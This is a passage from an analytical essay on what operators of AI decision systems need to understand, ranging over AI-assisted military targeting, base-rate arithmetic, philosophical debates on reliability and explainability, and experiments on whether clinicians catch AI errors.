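Both sides agree that a system brings together intelligence about suspected militants and that analysts use it. They disagree about whether it predicts who is a militant, whether its output served as a target list, and how carefully people reviewed it. Several officers gave broadly consistent accounts, which are hard to dismiss for that reason, but the officers are anonymous and the military has not published records that could confirm or refute their accounts. The 10 per cent error rate comes from the officers alone. If it held for all 37,000 people, about 3,700 would have been marked wrongly, but a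 check of a few hundred early cases can't establish that the rate held for everyone.

An analyst would need to understand the system under either account, because a database that merges two men with the same name can mislead her as badly as a prediction can. If the officers are right, ignorance was not the main problem, since they reportedly knew that about one name in ten was wrong and which mistakes were typical, but the procedure gave them no time to look for those mistakes.

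### Later cases in Iran and Ukraine

Much less is public about how the United States used AI against Iran in early 2026. US Central Command claimed to have struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* credits AI-assisted systems with helping to achieve this pace. That averages one target every 86 seconds, but checking each target could have taken longer, because many teams work at once and planners may have prepared the targets months earlier. The US military is investigating a strike on a school beside a naval base in the Iranian city of Minab. The strike killed an estimated 120 children. The Bloomberg report on the targeting doctrine mentions it but does not link it to AI.

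The best-documented later case involves a weapon rather than a system that recommends targets. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone hit a gas station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, and killed three civilians. According to Outlook India's account of a New York Times investigation, Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and forensic investigators identified a small Nvidia computer in the wreckage and software that appeared to use visual recognition to choose what to hit. They believe the software chose the propane tanks.

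How much the drone decided is less certain. The Times concluded that human operators had directed it towards the gas station before the software selected a specific target. Homeland Security News Wire reports that the drone apparently had no antenna for communicating with an operator, which led Ukrainian air defence commanders to call it fully autonomous. If people chose the gas station, they had a duty to verify that target when they chose it, and the software decided only which part of it to hit. If they sent the drone to look for targets in the area, they needed to know what the software would treat as a target. If the drone really had no link, nobody could have called off the attack after seeing civilians at the pumps, so whoever launched it had to make every necessary check beforehand.

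### Are tested performance figures enough?

Some people would object that this holds AI to a higher standard than other weapons. An artillery commander knows from tests how far from the aim point shells usually land, and she can keep them away from a hospital without knowing how a fuse works. If engineers have tested a targeting program properly, she could use its error rate in the same way. Explaining neural networks to her would take time and might give her false confidence. The program could also protect civilians better than a tired analyst reading 300 reports, so rejecting it because its workings are obscure could lead to more civilian deaths.

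The objection is right about the inner workings, but the comparison with artillery breaks down over the figures, because the error rate of a program that identifies people depends on who lives in the area. Imagine a program that correctly marks 90 per cent of fighters and wrongly marks 2 per cent of civilians. It examines 10,000 men in each of two towns:

| | Fighters among 10,000 men | Fighters marked | Civilians marked | Civilians' share of the list |
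|---|---|---|---|---|
| First town | 1,000 | 900 | 180 | 17 per cent |
| Second town | 100 | 90 | 198 | 69 per cent |

The program's test figures would be the same in both towns, but about one in six people on its list for the first town is a civilian, compared with more than two in three for the second. A commander who knew only that the program "wrongly marks 2 per cent of civilians" might approve both lists. She would need to know that the 2 per cent is a share of all the civilians in the town, not of the names on the list, and roughly how many fighters to expect.

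The 2 per cent can change too. During a war people flee, share phones and move in with relatives, so a pattern that once identified fighters may later match displaced families. Enemies also adapt on purpose, for example by using camouflage, decoys or jamming, or by giving their phones to somebody else. Homeland Security News Wire points out that the problem is worse for systems that keep learning after deployment, because they are no longer the version that was tested.

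GPS-guided shells also became much less accurate in Ukraine once Russian forces jammed their signals, but an artillery observer can often see that a shell has missed and correct the next one. When a program mistakes a civilian for a fighter, the bomb lands where the crew aimed it, and the records may list the victim as a fighter. Without a separate investigation, the error can count as a success in the next set of figures.

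Commanders need performance figures, and these can be enough if they also know where and on whom the engineers tested the system, what conditions make it fail, and whether those conditions have changed. Directive 3000.09 partly reflects this by requiring a new senior review for an autonomous weapon that has already had one if its algorithms, targets, environment or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially. It also requires the services to monitor for changes that call for more testing.

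The Pentagon probably does not do enough of this monitoring. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials responsible for ten of the department's more than 300 AI projects, including tools that identify targets. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes the results, which the auditors published in October. Six officials said their teams had identified risks in using the system in operations, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor it after deployment. Some projects were at an early stage, which may partly explain these answers. The division that helps teach staff the department's guidelines on responsible AI was allowed to hire ten people but had filled three of the posts as of February.

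## What would meaningful understanding of a system require?

Many rules for officials, companies and soldiers call for knowledge of a system's capabilities and limitations, but few specify how much is enough. That depends partly on why operators should understand the system. Ethical codes on AI discuss those reasons more openly than most laws do.

### Why ethical codes ask for understanding

The High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), written for the European Commission, recommends that organisations give users enough knowledge to work with an AI system and, where possible, to challenge it. The OECD's AI principles, adopted the same year, call for plain information about the factors behind an output, where that is feasible and useful. The World Health Organization's 2021 guidance on AI for health holds that people should remain in control of medical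 decisions and that those who use such systems need suitable training. None of these codes is legally binding, nor is UNESCO's *Recommendation on the ethics of artificial intelligence* (2021).

One reason they give is responsibility. UNESCO says it should always be possible to attribute responsibility for an AI system to a person or a legal entity, and that AI can never replace "ultimate human responsibility and accountability". The benefits agency could appear to satisfy this by putting the officer's name on every decision. But it would be unfair to blame her for the school cleaner's lost income if she had no way of knowing that the software sometimes counts one job as two. She can fairly be held responsible only if she knows enough to expect such errors.

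Another reason is respect for the person affected. Under UNESCO's text, people should be able to learn the reasons for a decision that affects their rights, and to put their case to a member of staff who can correct it. The cleaner cannot answer a score of 87, but if the officer can tell her that the agency believes she has two jobs, she can bring a letter from her employer.

The codes also aim to prevent harm. UNESCO wants a human to make the final decision when the effects may be irreversible or a matter of life and death. This protects people only if the human notices some of the software's errors, so the officer needs to know when the software tends to fail, even if she cannot explain any particular score.

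These reasons require different knowledge. A hospital might prevent a great deal of harm with a well-tested program that nobody can explain, and still owe a patient reasons for denying them an operation. Even with a detailed explanation of one score, the officer would not know how often such scores are wrong.

UNESCO's definition of explainability is very demanding if read literally, because it includes "the functioning of each algorithmic building block". No benefits officer could describe that, and engineers can do so only in part for a large language model. But UNESCO also lets the required level of explainability vary with the context and the impact. According to PANELFIT, an EU-funded project on research ethics and data protection, the EU guidelines similarly call for explanations that suit the recipient's expertise, and acknowledge that making a system easier to explain may make it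 less accurate. If that trade-off is real, somebody has to decide whether an operator must know why a system produced an output or only that the system is reliable.

### Must the operator know why an output arose?

Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, criticises the demanding view that a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output only if someone has shown how the algorithm arrived at it and she has reason to think that explanation is correct.

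In one of his examples, researchers used a system called BenevolentAI to search for existing drugs that might treat COVID-19, and it identified baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a candidate. A diagram linked the drug to a protein that helps the virus enter cells and to others involved in the body's inflammatory response. Some other candidates acted only on the first protein. A pharmacologist could check each link in the research literature without having to trust the software.

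A line under the score reading "two employers" would help the benefits officer in a similar way. She would know to open the payslip, which would show that the cleaner has only one employer.

But people usually cannot get a complete account of how a program produced its output. The philosopher Paul Humphreys, writing about computer simulations, called a process *epistemically opaque* to a person who does not know all the elements that bear on whether its result is justified. It is *essentially* opaque if human beings could not know them all, given their limits. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, distinguish being unable to see every step from seeing them all but being unable to check them in any reasonable time. Someone who knows a computer's circuits could justify each step of a program that prints "hello world", but nobody could do that for a climate simulation.

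If justified belief required checking every step, nobody could justifiably believe a weather forecast. Defenders of explanation can answer that they ask only for the main factors behind an output.

In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) raise a stronger objection to this modest version. A second program usually identifies the main factors. It might, for example, colour the parts of a skin photograph that mattered most to a cancer classifier. The picture is persuasive, but it may leave out the factor that decided the case, and the doctor has no more insight into the second program than into the first. To trust the explanation, she would need an explanation of the second program, then of whatever produced that explanation, and so on.

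For high-stakes decisions, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin would avoid this regress by using only models that people can read directly. A fraud score, for example, could be the sum of a short list of points, such as 40 for a mismatch in income and 10 for a late form. Durán and Jongsma fear that giving up opaque models would defeat much of the purpose of medical AI. Both views may be right, but for different tasks. A points list might do nearly as well as a neural network on tax records, but it is hard to imagine one that would work on X-rays.

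The regress also matters less if the operator treats an explanation as a lead to check. If the explanation tool shows "two employers" and the officer opens the payslip, she catches the mistake whether or not the tool is transparent, because the payslip is her evidence. If the tool shows the wrong factor, she loses a minute and may miss the real fault, but that is a practical problem rather than a philosophical one. Her position is much worse if she takes "two employers" as confirmation without checking the payslip. Experiments are needed to establish whether explanations help people catch errors.

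### Is good evidence of reliability enough?

Durán and his co-authors defend an alternative called *computational reliabilism*. It adapts the philosopher Alvin Goldman's theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman compared such a process to a good espresso machine, whose next cup is likely to be good too. By this theory, if a program calculates chemotherapy doses reliably, doctors are justified in believing a dose is right even if nobody can follow the calculations.

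Durán and Formanek list four sources of evidence that a program is reliable. Developers can test whether it computes what they intended and whether its results match real-world measurements. They can check whether models built on different assumptions agree. They can look at how similar methods have succeeded or failed. They can also draw on expert judgement, which Durán and Formanek consider rather weak by itself because it may be idiosyncratic. Durán and Formanek offer no way to measure how much each source adds, so a hospital that has two of the four still has to decide whether that is enough.

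Goldman holds that a person can be justified by using a reliable process even if she has no idea that it is reliable, but Durán and Formanek expect researchers to give reasons for trusting the methods used to show that a program is reliable. A rule for operators needs to require at least that much, because an officer who has never seen evidence about her software would approve its recommendations in the same way if the software were worthless.

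Doctors already rely on things they cannot fully explain. Durán and Jongsma point out that doctors remain responsible for their use of MRI scanners even though they do not fully understand how the machines work. A review of the debate, *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, quotes a similar argument that clinicians do not need an in-depth explanation of each recommendation if they are satisfied that the technology is accurate and reliable.

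A high test score does not make a program reliable in this sense. In 2016 the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network on more than 1,850 identity photographs to tell "criminals" from "non-criminals" by their faces. It scored 0.954 on a standard measure, the probability of ranking a random member of one group above a random member of the other. (Durán treats this as about 95 per cent accuracy, which is a different quantity.) When Wu and Zhang retrained the network on randomly shuffled labels, it did no better than chance, which suggested that the original result was not a fluke of the method.

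Durán still considers the program unreliable. Crime depends on laws, circumstances and who gets convicted, and the program had no connection to any accepted knowledge about these. The network may have found a real difference between the two sets of photographs that is unrelated to criminality. Durán also doubts that the program would do as well on a larger, more varied collection.

The philosopher Emily Sullivan argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022) that a model's complexity is less of an obstacle to understanding than *link uncertainty*, a lack of scientific evidence connecting the model to the part of the world it is meant to represent. No such evidence connects the curve of a person's mouth with theft. Dermatologists, however, have long known that a mole's appearance carries information about cancer, so even an opaque program that classifies photographs of moles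 can add to what doctors understand.

But evidence that a link exists does not show that a particular program uses it. Suppose dermatologists tend to place a ruler beside the moles that worry them before taking a photograph. A program could then learn to recognise rulers, and the science of moles would make it seem more credible than it is. Sullivan could reply that she asks for some high-level knowledge of how the model works, and that developers can test for this fault by cropping out the rulers. They could do this without understanding every calculation, but someone would first have to suspect that the rulers matter.

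### When a track record runs out

A system that is reliable in one place may not be reliable in another. Durán describes Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments, as successful in the United States, although reports found many of IBM's claims exaggerated. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its recommendations matched or came close to those of local doctors. Its American record gave those doctors little reason to prefer it to their own judgement, although the disagreement doesn't prove that the system was wrong.

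Time can have the same effect. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, imagine a program that judges how severe a patient's cancer is. Some patients live near a toxic factory, so the program is more likely to give a serious diagnosis when a scan from that postcode is unclear. At first this is correct. If the factory closes five years later, the program may keep sending people from the area for surgery they do not need. The mistake is hard to detect afterwards because a patient who loses a harmless tumour looks like one whom surgery has saved. Véliz and colleagues conclude that only randomised trials would reveal it.

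That conclusion seems too strong. A local doctor who knew that the program used postcodes and that the factory had closed would have good reason to suspect it without any trial. She would not need to know how the program weighs a postcode against a scan. But knowing only its excellent past record would not have alerted her.

The best argument against relying on track records alone is that evidence of reliability comes from past cases, and judging whether it still holds requires knowing what the system depends on. Véliz and colleagues accept that doctors have long used treatments they did not understand, such as aspirin. But aspirin works the same way every year, while many algorithms change as they take in new information.

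*From Hallucination to Reliability* (2025) argues that generative models inevitably invent some of their output and that nobody can trace these inventions to one faulty part of the process. It concludes that computational reliabilism is inadequate for rigorous science unless it accounts for the nature and source of a model's errors. A lawyer who knows that a chatbot gets most citations right has the same difficulty on a smaller scale, because the false citations look like the real ones.

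Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Response to our reviewers*, reply that their list of evidence was never complete and can include other kinds, such as a program's estimate of its own uncertainty. They also say that doctors should, at a minimum, be able to judge whether an output is reasonable for the diagnosis in question and understand the input data and its quality. They agree with a critic that doctors don't need to become programmers.

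This reply is a larger concession than it may seem, because a doctor who understands the inputs and can tell when an output is unreasonable knows much more than a success rate. The two camps are therefore fairly close on what an operator should know about a system in general, but they still disagree about whether she must also know why it produced a particular output.

What a doctor must understand about a system depends partly on what she will do with its output. Durán and Jongsma hold that reliability can justify a doctor in believing a result but not in acting on it. Suppose a reliable program reports that a premature baby has an increased risk of sepsis, a dangerous infection. Doctors who all believe the program and put safety first can still disagree about treatment. Some would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for the first symptoms because antibiotics have side effects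 and the baby may never fall ill.

The officer is in a similar position. She might reasonably believe that claims scoring 87 are worth investigating, but this does not justify stopping a cleaner's income before anyone has investigated. *From understanding to justifying*, which applies the theory to AI in forensic science, makes clear that the theory tolerates occasional errors as long as the algorithm is reliable overall. That is sensible for a laboratory choosing its tools, but a defendant or a cleaner wants to know whether her own case is one of the errors, and she cannot learn that from an overall reliability figure.

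A more cautious recent restatement, *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026), holds that reliability gives people reasons to use outputs in action and further deliberation, but that other facts can defeat these reasons. A payslip that shows only one job would be such a fact. The paper also proposes to count *complementarity* as evidence of reliability. A person and an AI system have it when they do better together than either does alone. This proposal rightly focuses on joint performance, because the cleaner's income depends on how well the officer and the software work together, which a test of the software alone would not measure.

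### Knowledge, power and responsibility

The officer's knowledge helps the cleaner only if the officer can use it. Sterz and colleagues therefore hold that, to reduce risk, a person overseeing a system needs causal power, self-control and fitting intentions as well as sufficient knowledge, which they call epistemic access. The officer has self-control if she can decide on a course of action and carry it through. Her intentions are fitting if she wants to reduce the risk, with due regard for other people's interests.

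Besides facts about the system, epistemic access requires the person to know which action would reduce the risk and what else that action would do. If the officer realises that the cleaner's score is wrong but believes that clicking "reject" will send the file to the police, she may still approve the recommendation. She sometimes needs social or cultural knowledge too, but she can be unsure about many things as long as she knows enough to do the job.

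A person can know everything relevant and still not meet the other conditions. Someone who monitors a fleet of self-driving vehicles will eventually stop paying attention if nothing ever happens, however well she was trained. A racist who oversees a university's admissions software might understand it perfectly and use that understanding to demote applicants of colour it had ranked highly.

Sterz and colleagues argue that knowledge, power and self-control are also what makes a person morally responsible. On their account, an effective overseer is a morally responsible person with fitting intentions. The codes demand responsibility, but recording the officer's name in the log does not make her responsible for errors she lacks the knowledge or power to prevent. The agency may be responsible for them, since it chose the software and set her workload. The account also allows several people to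 share responsibility.

One weakness of the account is that it seems to make ignorance an excuse. If the officer skips every training session and never opens the help page, she lacks sufficient knowledge, so on a literal reading she is not responsible for the wrong decisions that follow. Most people would disagree. We can probably answer this objection by holding her responsible for the earlier choice to skip training that she knew about and could have attended. The judge in *Flycatcher* took a similar view of the lawyer who used a method he knew to be unreliable.

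Debates about autonomous weapons produced a second account of this kind. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven argue that a person can press the button and still lack meaningful control. They propose two conditions for such control.

Their *tracking* condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. For example, a commander may want to attack only fighters and use a program that marks men by their phone contacts. Once displaced families share phones, the program no longer responds to the commander's reason, even if an analyst approves every name.

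The *tracing* condition requires that what the system does can be traced to at least one person who designed or uses it and who properly understands it. That person must appreciate what the system can do and what effects it may have, and recognise that others may rightly hold her responsible for those effects.

The phrase "at least one person" is a problem because an engineer at the provider might understand the program and accept responsibility for it while the analyst who approves the targets understands nothing. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven could answer that an engineer who does not know about the displaced families does not appreciate the program's effects in this war. That answer works for the example, but it also shows that the missing knowledge is local, and people near the decision are the most likely to have it.

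Still, no one person needs to know everything. A bank's loan officers can leave understanding the credit model to the bank's analysts if the analysts tell them anything that could change a loan decision.

### What an operator should be able to say

That part consists of six things: the system's purpose, what its output means, its error rates for the people it is judging now, its known failures, the information it lacks, and the signs that conditions have changed. An operator who understands a system in the basic sense could explain each of them in her own words. For the fraud score, with invented figures, her answers might run as follows:

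| Topic | An adequate answer from the benefits officer |
|---|---|
| Purpose | "It looks for claims where the income may be wrong. It can't show that anyone lied." |
| Meaning of the output | "An 87 means that the claim resembles others that turned out to be fraud 30 times in 100." |
| Error rates for this population | "So 70 of 100 such claims are not fraud. For people with several short contracts it's more like 85." |
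| Known failures | "If an employer changes its registered name, it may count one job twice." |
| Information it lacks | "It doesn't read payslips, leases or letters." |
| Signs of change | "More people winning their appeals, a new tax form, or new rules on who can claim." |

She could learn all this in an afternoon without any programming, and she can act on each answer. She reads the payslips herself because the software does not. She also double-checks any claimant who seems to have two jobs with similar pay, because the software can mistake a renamed employer for a second one.

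The list goes beyond Article 14 of the EU AI Act by including an understanding of the system's input. Sterz and colleagues note that Article 14(4) mentions interpreting the output but not understanding the input. In the cleaner's case, the input was the problem, because the tax records were misleading.

Leaving operators without such knowledge can lead to serious harm. Durán describes the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine whose software faults caused patients to receive overdoses. Its developers had not tested the software thoroughly, its error messages were often cryptic, and its operators had too little training to understand the messages or respond to them. An operator who knew what a message might mean would have had a reason to stop the treatment, even though better training could not have removed the faults.

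The list leaves out why the system gave a particular output. Someone choosing which claims to examine more closely can often manage without knowing this. An officer who stops a payment owes the claimant reasons for the decision, not for the score. She can give those reasons herself if she has compared the payslips with the claim form. Otherwise, an explanation of the score would only help her defend a decision she did not make.

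Véliz and colleagues describe a harder case, in which a program recommends a course of chemotherapy. The recommendation may contain a judgement about how much pain is worth bearing for a few more months of life. If doctor and patient cannot see that judgement, they cannot disagree with it. Durán and Jongsma propose that such a program rank suitable treatments, with doctors or the program adding the risks and side effects, so that the patient can choose. For systems like this, "purpose" has to include what the system maximises. A doctor should be able to say, for instance, that the program ranks treatments by expected survival and takes no account of pain.

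General-purpose chatbots fit the list less well. They have no single purpose, their providers replace them every few months, and an error rate for one task is little guide to the error rate for another. A lawyer who asks a chatbot to summarise a lease may have to admit that nobody has measured how often it gets leases wrong. Knowing this is still useful, because it gives her a reason to check the summary against the lease.

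### Why "96 per cent accurate" is not enough

Error rates are the item people most often replace with a single figure. For example, a hypothetical program analyses heart sounds and raises an alert when it detects signs of disease. Its *sensitivity* is 97 per cent, so it raises an alert for 97 of every 100 patients who have the disease. Its *specificity* is 89 per cent, so it clears 89 of every 100 patients who do not have the disease and raises a false alert for the other 11. These figures come from an experiment on heart sounds.

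A doctor who sees an alert wants to know something else, namely how likely it is that this patient is ill. That depends on the *prevalence*, the share of patients who have the disease. If *p* is the prevalence, then

share of alerts that are right = (0.97 × *p*) ÷ (0.97 × *p* + 0.11 × (1 − *p*))

The top of the fraction counts the correct alerts, and the bottom counts all of them. Suppose one doctor screens the general public, where 5 per cent have the disease, and another works in a specialist clinic, where half the patients do. Each sees 10,000 people:

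| | Public screening (5 per cent ill) | Specialist clinic (50 per cent ill) |
|---|---|---|
| Ill, with an alert | 485 | 4,850 |
| Ill, but missed | 15 | 150 |
| Healthy, with a false alert | 1,045 | 550 |
| Healthy and cleared | 8,455 | 4,450 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 32 per cent | 90 per cent |
| Share of all results that are right | 89 per cent | 93 per cent |

The program has the same sensitivity and specificity in both places, but its alerts are nearly always right in the clinic, while about two in three are false at the public screening. A specialist who has learned to trust the program at work will probably trust it far too much when helping at a screening day. The two towns in the targeting example differed in the same way.

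Suppose the doctor knows only that the program is "96 per cent accurate". Accuracy normally means the share of all results that are right, and the bottom row shows that this also depends on the patients. With this sensitivity and specificity, the program would reach 96 per cent only if seven in eight of the people in the test were ill. A provider could honestly report the figure from such a test, but it would be wrong for both doctors.

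Even with an accuracy figure from the right population, she would not know how likely an alert is to be right. Suppose two other programs were used at the public screening, where 500 of 10,000 people are ill. One finds only 100 of the 500 but never raises a false alert. The other finds all 500 but also raises 400 false alerts. Both make 400 mistakes, so both are 96 per cent accurate, but an alert from the first is always right, while an alert from the second is right only 56 per cent of the time. A program that cleared everybody would be 95 per cent accurate, compared with 89 per cent for the heart-sound program.

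The calculation also shows a gap in computational reliabilism. Durán defines a reliable algorithm as one that produces true outputs most of the time. Counting all its outputs, the heart-sound program meets this definition at the public screening, but most of its alerts are false. Whether a doctor is justified in believing an alert therefore depends on which outputs she counts, and the definition does not specify which. She should count only the alerts, because she is deciding whether to believe one.

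A 32 per cent chance of heart disease is about six times the 5 per cent she would have assumed without the program. That is high enough to send the patient for an ultrasound scan, but too low to tell him that he is ill. She doesn't have to do the arithmetic herself, because the deployer can print "about one alert in three is right here" beside each alert. Someone has to keep that sentence up to date. If family doctors began to send only patients with chest pain, the prevalence would rise and so would the share of correct alerts. The sensitivity and specificity might also change, because people with symptoms may have more advanced disease that is easier to hear.

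## Do informed people catch AI errors?

An operator who can explain all six topics in the last section might still approve a wrong output. Researchers have tested how often this happens, mainly with doctors. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) told 48 participants how well a program classified heart sounds, then made the program worse without warning them.

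### A heart-sound program that stops working

The participants were 11 experienced physicians, 19 residents and 18 final-year medical students. All of them learned which recordings the developers had used to train the program and how it had performed in validation (96 per cent accuracy, 97 per cent sensitivity and 89 per cent specificity). The screening example in the last section uses these figures.

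Each participant classified 40 recordings as normal or abnormal, in four blocks of ten. The researchers edited the program's recommendations so that 90 per cent were right in the first block, 60 per cent in the second, 50 per cent in the third and none in the fourth. In the last block they also showed pictures from recordings other than the ones playing, as a further sign that something was wrong.

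Half of the participants saw the program's recommendation before they heard each recording. The others had to listen and answer first, then saw the recommendation and could revise their answer. Psychologists call this second procedure *cognitive forcing*. It resembles the workflow in which the benefits officer notes her own view of the payslips before seeing the score.

Participants' accuracy with AI assistance fell from 81 per cent in the first block to 58 per cent in the last. Every recommendation in the last block was wrong and there were only two possible answers, so participants overrode 58 per cent of those recommendations, compared with the roughly 50 per cent expected from random guessing.

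Judging the recordings before seeing the recommendation did not help. In the last block, the final answers of participants who judged first were correct 52 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for those who saw the recommendation first. The researchers had predicted the opposite. Over all four blocks the two groups did about equally well, so this is only weak evidence that judging first does harm. Participants who judged first gave initial answers that were about as accurate at the end as at the beginning, so they could still classify the recordings, but they gave up correct answers after seeing wrong recommendations.

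Only six of the 48 (12.5 per cent) reported the decline without prompting. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 (37.5 per cent) said it had become less reliable.

Simple arithmetic helps explain why so few noticed. Suppose a doctor working alone is right about eight recordings in ten, and her mistakes are unrelated to the program's. She would expect to disagree with the program on about three in ten recordings in the first block, four in the second and five in the third. That increase is small, and a disagreement doesn't tell her who is wrong. In the last block she would disagree on eight in ten, which should be hard to miss unless she has begun to doubt herself by then.

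The participants' ratings suggest that many did. In the group that judged first, participants' confidence in their first answers fell over the experiment, although the accuracy of those answers did not. Their confidence also fell sooner than their trust in the program. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96 per cent led people to question their own judgement before they questioned the program. That figure was too high for these recordings. Half of them were abnormal, as in the specialist clinic described in the last section, and with that proportion such a program would be right only 93 per cent of the time.

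The experiment has several limits. Nearly half of the participants had no professional experience, although experience did not affect the results. They judged recordings in a quiet room, without a patient or any other clinical information. The program always deteriorated in the same order, so practice or tiredness may explain part of the pattern. The last block combined a total failure with mismatched pictures, so it is unclear which mattered more. Real faults are often subtler and real doctors are busier, which would probably make errors harder to catch. All participants received the validation figures, so the experiment does not show whether the figures helped or hindered them.

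### When does review improve on the AI?

In the first block, the program was right 90 per cent of the time, but the participants using it were right only 81 per cent. In the later blocks, the participants did better than the program. Whether review helps depends on both how reliable the AI is and how many errors people catch.

Take any AI that answers yes or no, and suppose that

- the AI is right with probability *a*
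- the operator overrides a share *h* of its wrong outputs
- she also overrides a share *f* of its right outputs.

With only two possible answers, overriding a wrong output always gives the right answer, and overriding a right output always gives a wrong one. The final decision is therefore right if the AI is right and she leaves its output alone, or if the AI is wrong and she overrides it:

final accuracy = *a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*h*

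Without review, accuracy would simply be *a*. Her corrections add (1 − *a*)*h*, and her mistaken overrides subtract *af*. Review improves accuracy only if the first quantity is larger than the second, which means that

*h* ÷ *f* > *a* ÷ (1 − *a*)

Suppose an officer overrides 60 per cent of wrong outputs and 5 per cent of right ones, so that *h* ÷ *f* is 12. If the AI is right 90 per cent of the time, her review raises accuracy only if this ratio exceeds 9, which it does. Out of 1,000 outputs, she corrects 60 of the 100 wrong ones and spoils 45 of the 900 right ones, which raises accuracy to 91.5 per cent. If the AI is right 99 per cent of the time, the ratio has to exceed 99. She is just as good at her job, but she now corrects six outputs and spoils about 50, and accuracy falls to 94.65 per cent. Her review lowers accuracy once the AI is right more than about 92 per cent of the time.

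The formula also implies that, to end up at 81 per cent in the first heart-sound block, participants must have overridden between about 10 and 21 per cent of the right recommendations. The lower figure applies if they caught none of the wrong recommendations, and the higher if they caught all of them.

This calculation treats all errors as equally harmful, which is often unreasonable. Suppose the agency's officers review only recommendations to stop a payment. An officer who catches a wrong stop saves somebody's income, but if she cancels a correct one, the agency loses money until the next check. With the 99 per cent AI, her review would still be worthwhile if wrongly stopping a payment did more than about eight times as much harm as wrongly continuing one.

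The two override rates also depend on each other. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, analyse oversight with signal detection theory, which separates how well a person can tell errors from correct outputs (*sensitivity*) from how readily they report an error on given evidence (*response bias*). An officer who decides to be more suspicious will catch more wrong outputs, but she will also reject more right ones. She needs greater sensitivity to do the first without the second.

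The four officers in the table have the same sensitivity and differ only in how much evidence they want before they override. The table uses the theory's standard model, in which the evidence of error follows one bell curve for correct outputs and another of the same width for wrong ones.

| The officer overrides | Wrong outputs overridden | Right outputs overridden | Final accuracy, AI right 90 per cent of the time | Final accuracy, AI right 99 per cent of the time |
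|---|---|---|---|---|
| On a slight suspicion | 85 per cent | 20 per cent | 80.5 per cent | 80.1 per cent |
| On some evidence | 60 per cent | 5 per cent | 91.5 per cent | 94.65 per cent |
| On strong evidence | 33 per cent | 1 per cent | 92.4 per cent | 98.3 per cent |
| Only when the error is glaring | 12 per cent | 0.1 per cent | 91.1 per cent | 99.02 per cent |

When the AI is 99 per cent accurate, only the officer who overrides almost nothing improves on it, and only by 0.02 percentage points. An officer who rarely disagrees with a very reliable system may therefore be acting sensibly, if the errors she lets through are no worse than the ones she would introduce. To check this, an agency would have to know which outputs were wrong, for instance by planting errors in a seeded-error test.

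Sensitivity depends largely on what the officer can see. Gaube and colleagues, who also treat monitoring as a signal detection task, report that people can miss relevant cues because of poorly designed screens, too little time, or gaps in attention, motivation or training. The payslip is one such cue. A reminder about automation bias, such as providers might add to satisfy Article 14(4) of the EU AI Act, would probably make her more suspicious of every score but no better at picking out the wrong ones.

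### Forty clinicians reading knee scans

Human review can improve considerably on a fairly accurate AI. In *Artificial intelligence suppression as a strategy to mitigate artificial intelligence automation bias*, Wang, Ding and colleagues (2023) asked 40 clinicians from 20 hospitals to look for a torn ligament in 200 knee MRI scans. Each clinician read all the scans twice, once with an AI's diagnosis and once without, at least two weeks apart and in random order. Beforehand, they learned how the AI had performed in tests and saw examples of its right and wrong diagnoses. The screen showed the AI's confidence in each diagnosis, and the researchers told the clinicians not to rely completely on the AI, especially when its confidence was low.

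With the AI, average accuracy rose from 87.2 to 96.4 per cent. Sports medicine specialists gained the least, from 96.5 to 98.2 per cent, and doctors without that training gained the most, from 79.0 to 95.5 per cent.

The override rates can be calculated from the published breakdown. The AI was right in about 91 per cent of readings. Clinicians reached the right diagnosis in roughly two-thirds of the readings where the AI was wrong, and a wrong diagnosis in fewer than 1 per cent of those where it was right. The ratio of the two rates is about 100, far above the ratio of about 10 that clinicians needed to improve on the AI. These clinicians caught only somewhat more of the AI's errors than the heart-sound participants did, but they rejected its correct outputs much less often.

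The clinicians still showed automation bias. In 8,000 readings, they corrected a mistake after seeing a correct AI diagnosis 833 times. They gave up a correct answer after seeing a wrong AI diagnosis 132 times, which accounted for 45.5 per cent of the mistakes that remained. When the AI was wrong, clinicians who had been right without it switched to a wrong answer about one time in four. All 20 clinicians interviewed afterwards denied that the AI had misled them.

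The screen had marked many of the misleading diagnoses as doubtful, and the researchers had specifically warned about diagnoses marked this way. They therefore calculated that withholding the system's diagnosis for the 16 riskiest scans would have reduced misleading events by 41.7 per cent and helpful corrections by only 3.2 per cent. However, total mistakes would have fallen only from 290 to 265, and the researchers derived both the rule and the estimate from the same readings. Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026) extended the idea in *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, using a second model to select which predictions to withhold, and found that this can improve the joint performance of people and AI.

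The knee study was also a laboratory test of a single diagnosis, and two of its authors worked for an AI company. Its clinicians knew the cases were part of a test, which may have made them more careful than they would be in routine practice.

### Results across many experiments

A 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 370 comparisons from 106 experiments, most of them with older kinds of AI. People working with AI did better than people alone, but worse on average than the better of the two alone. According to a summary in *Confirmation bias* (2025), the combination usually beat both when the human was stronger, and fell short of the AI when the AI was stronger. The studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no clear average loss, so newer systems might be easier to work with.

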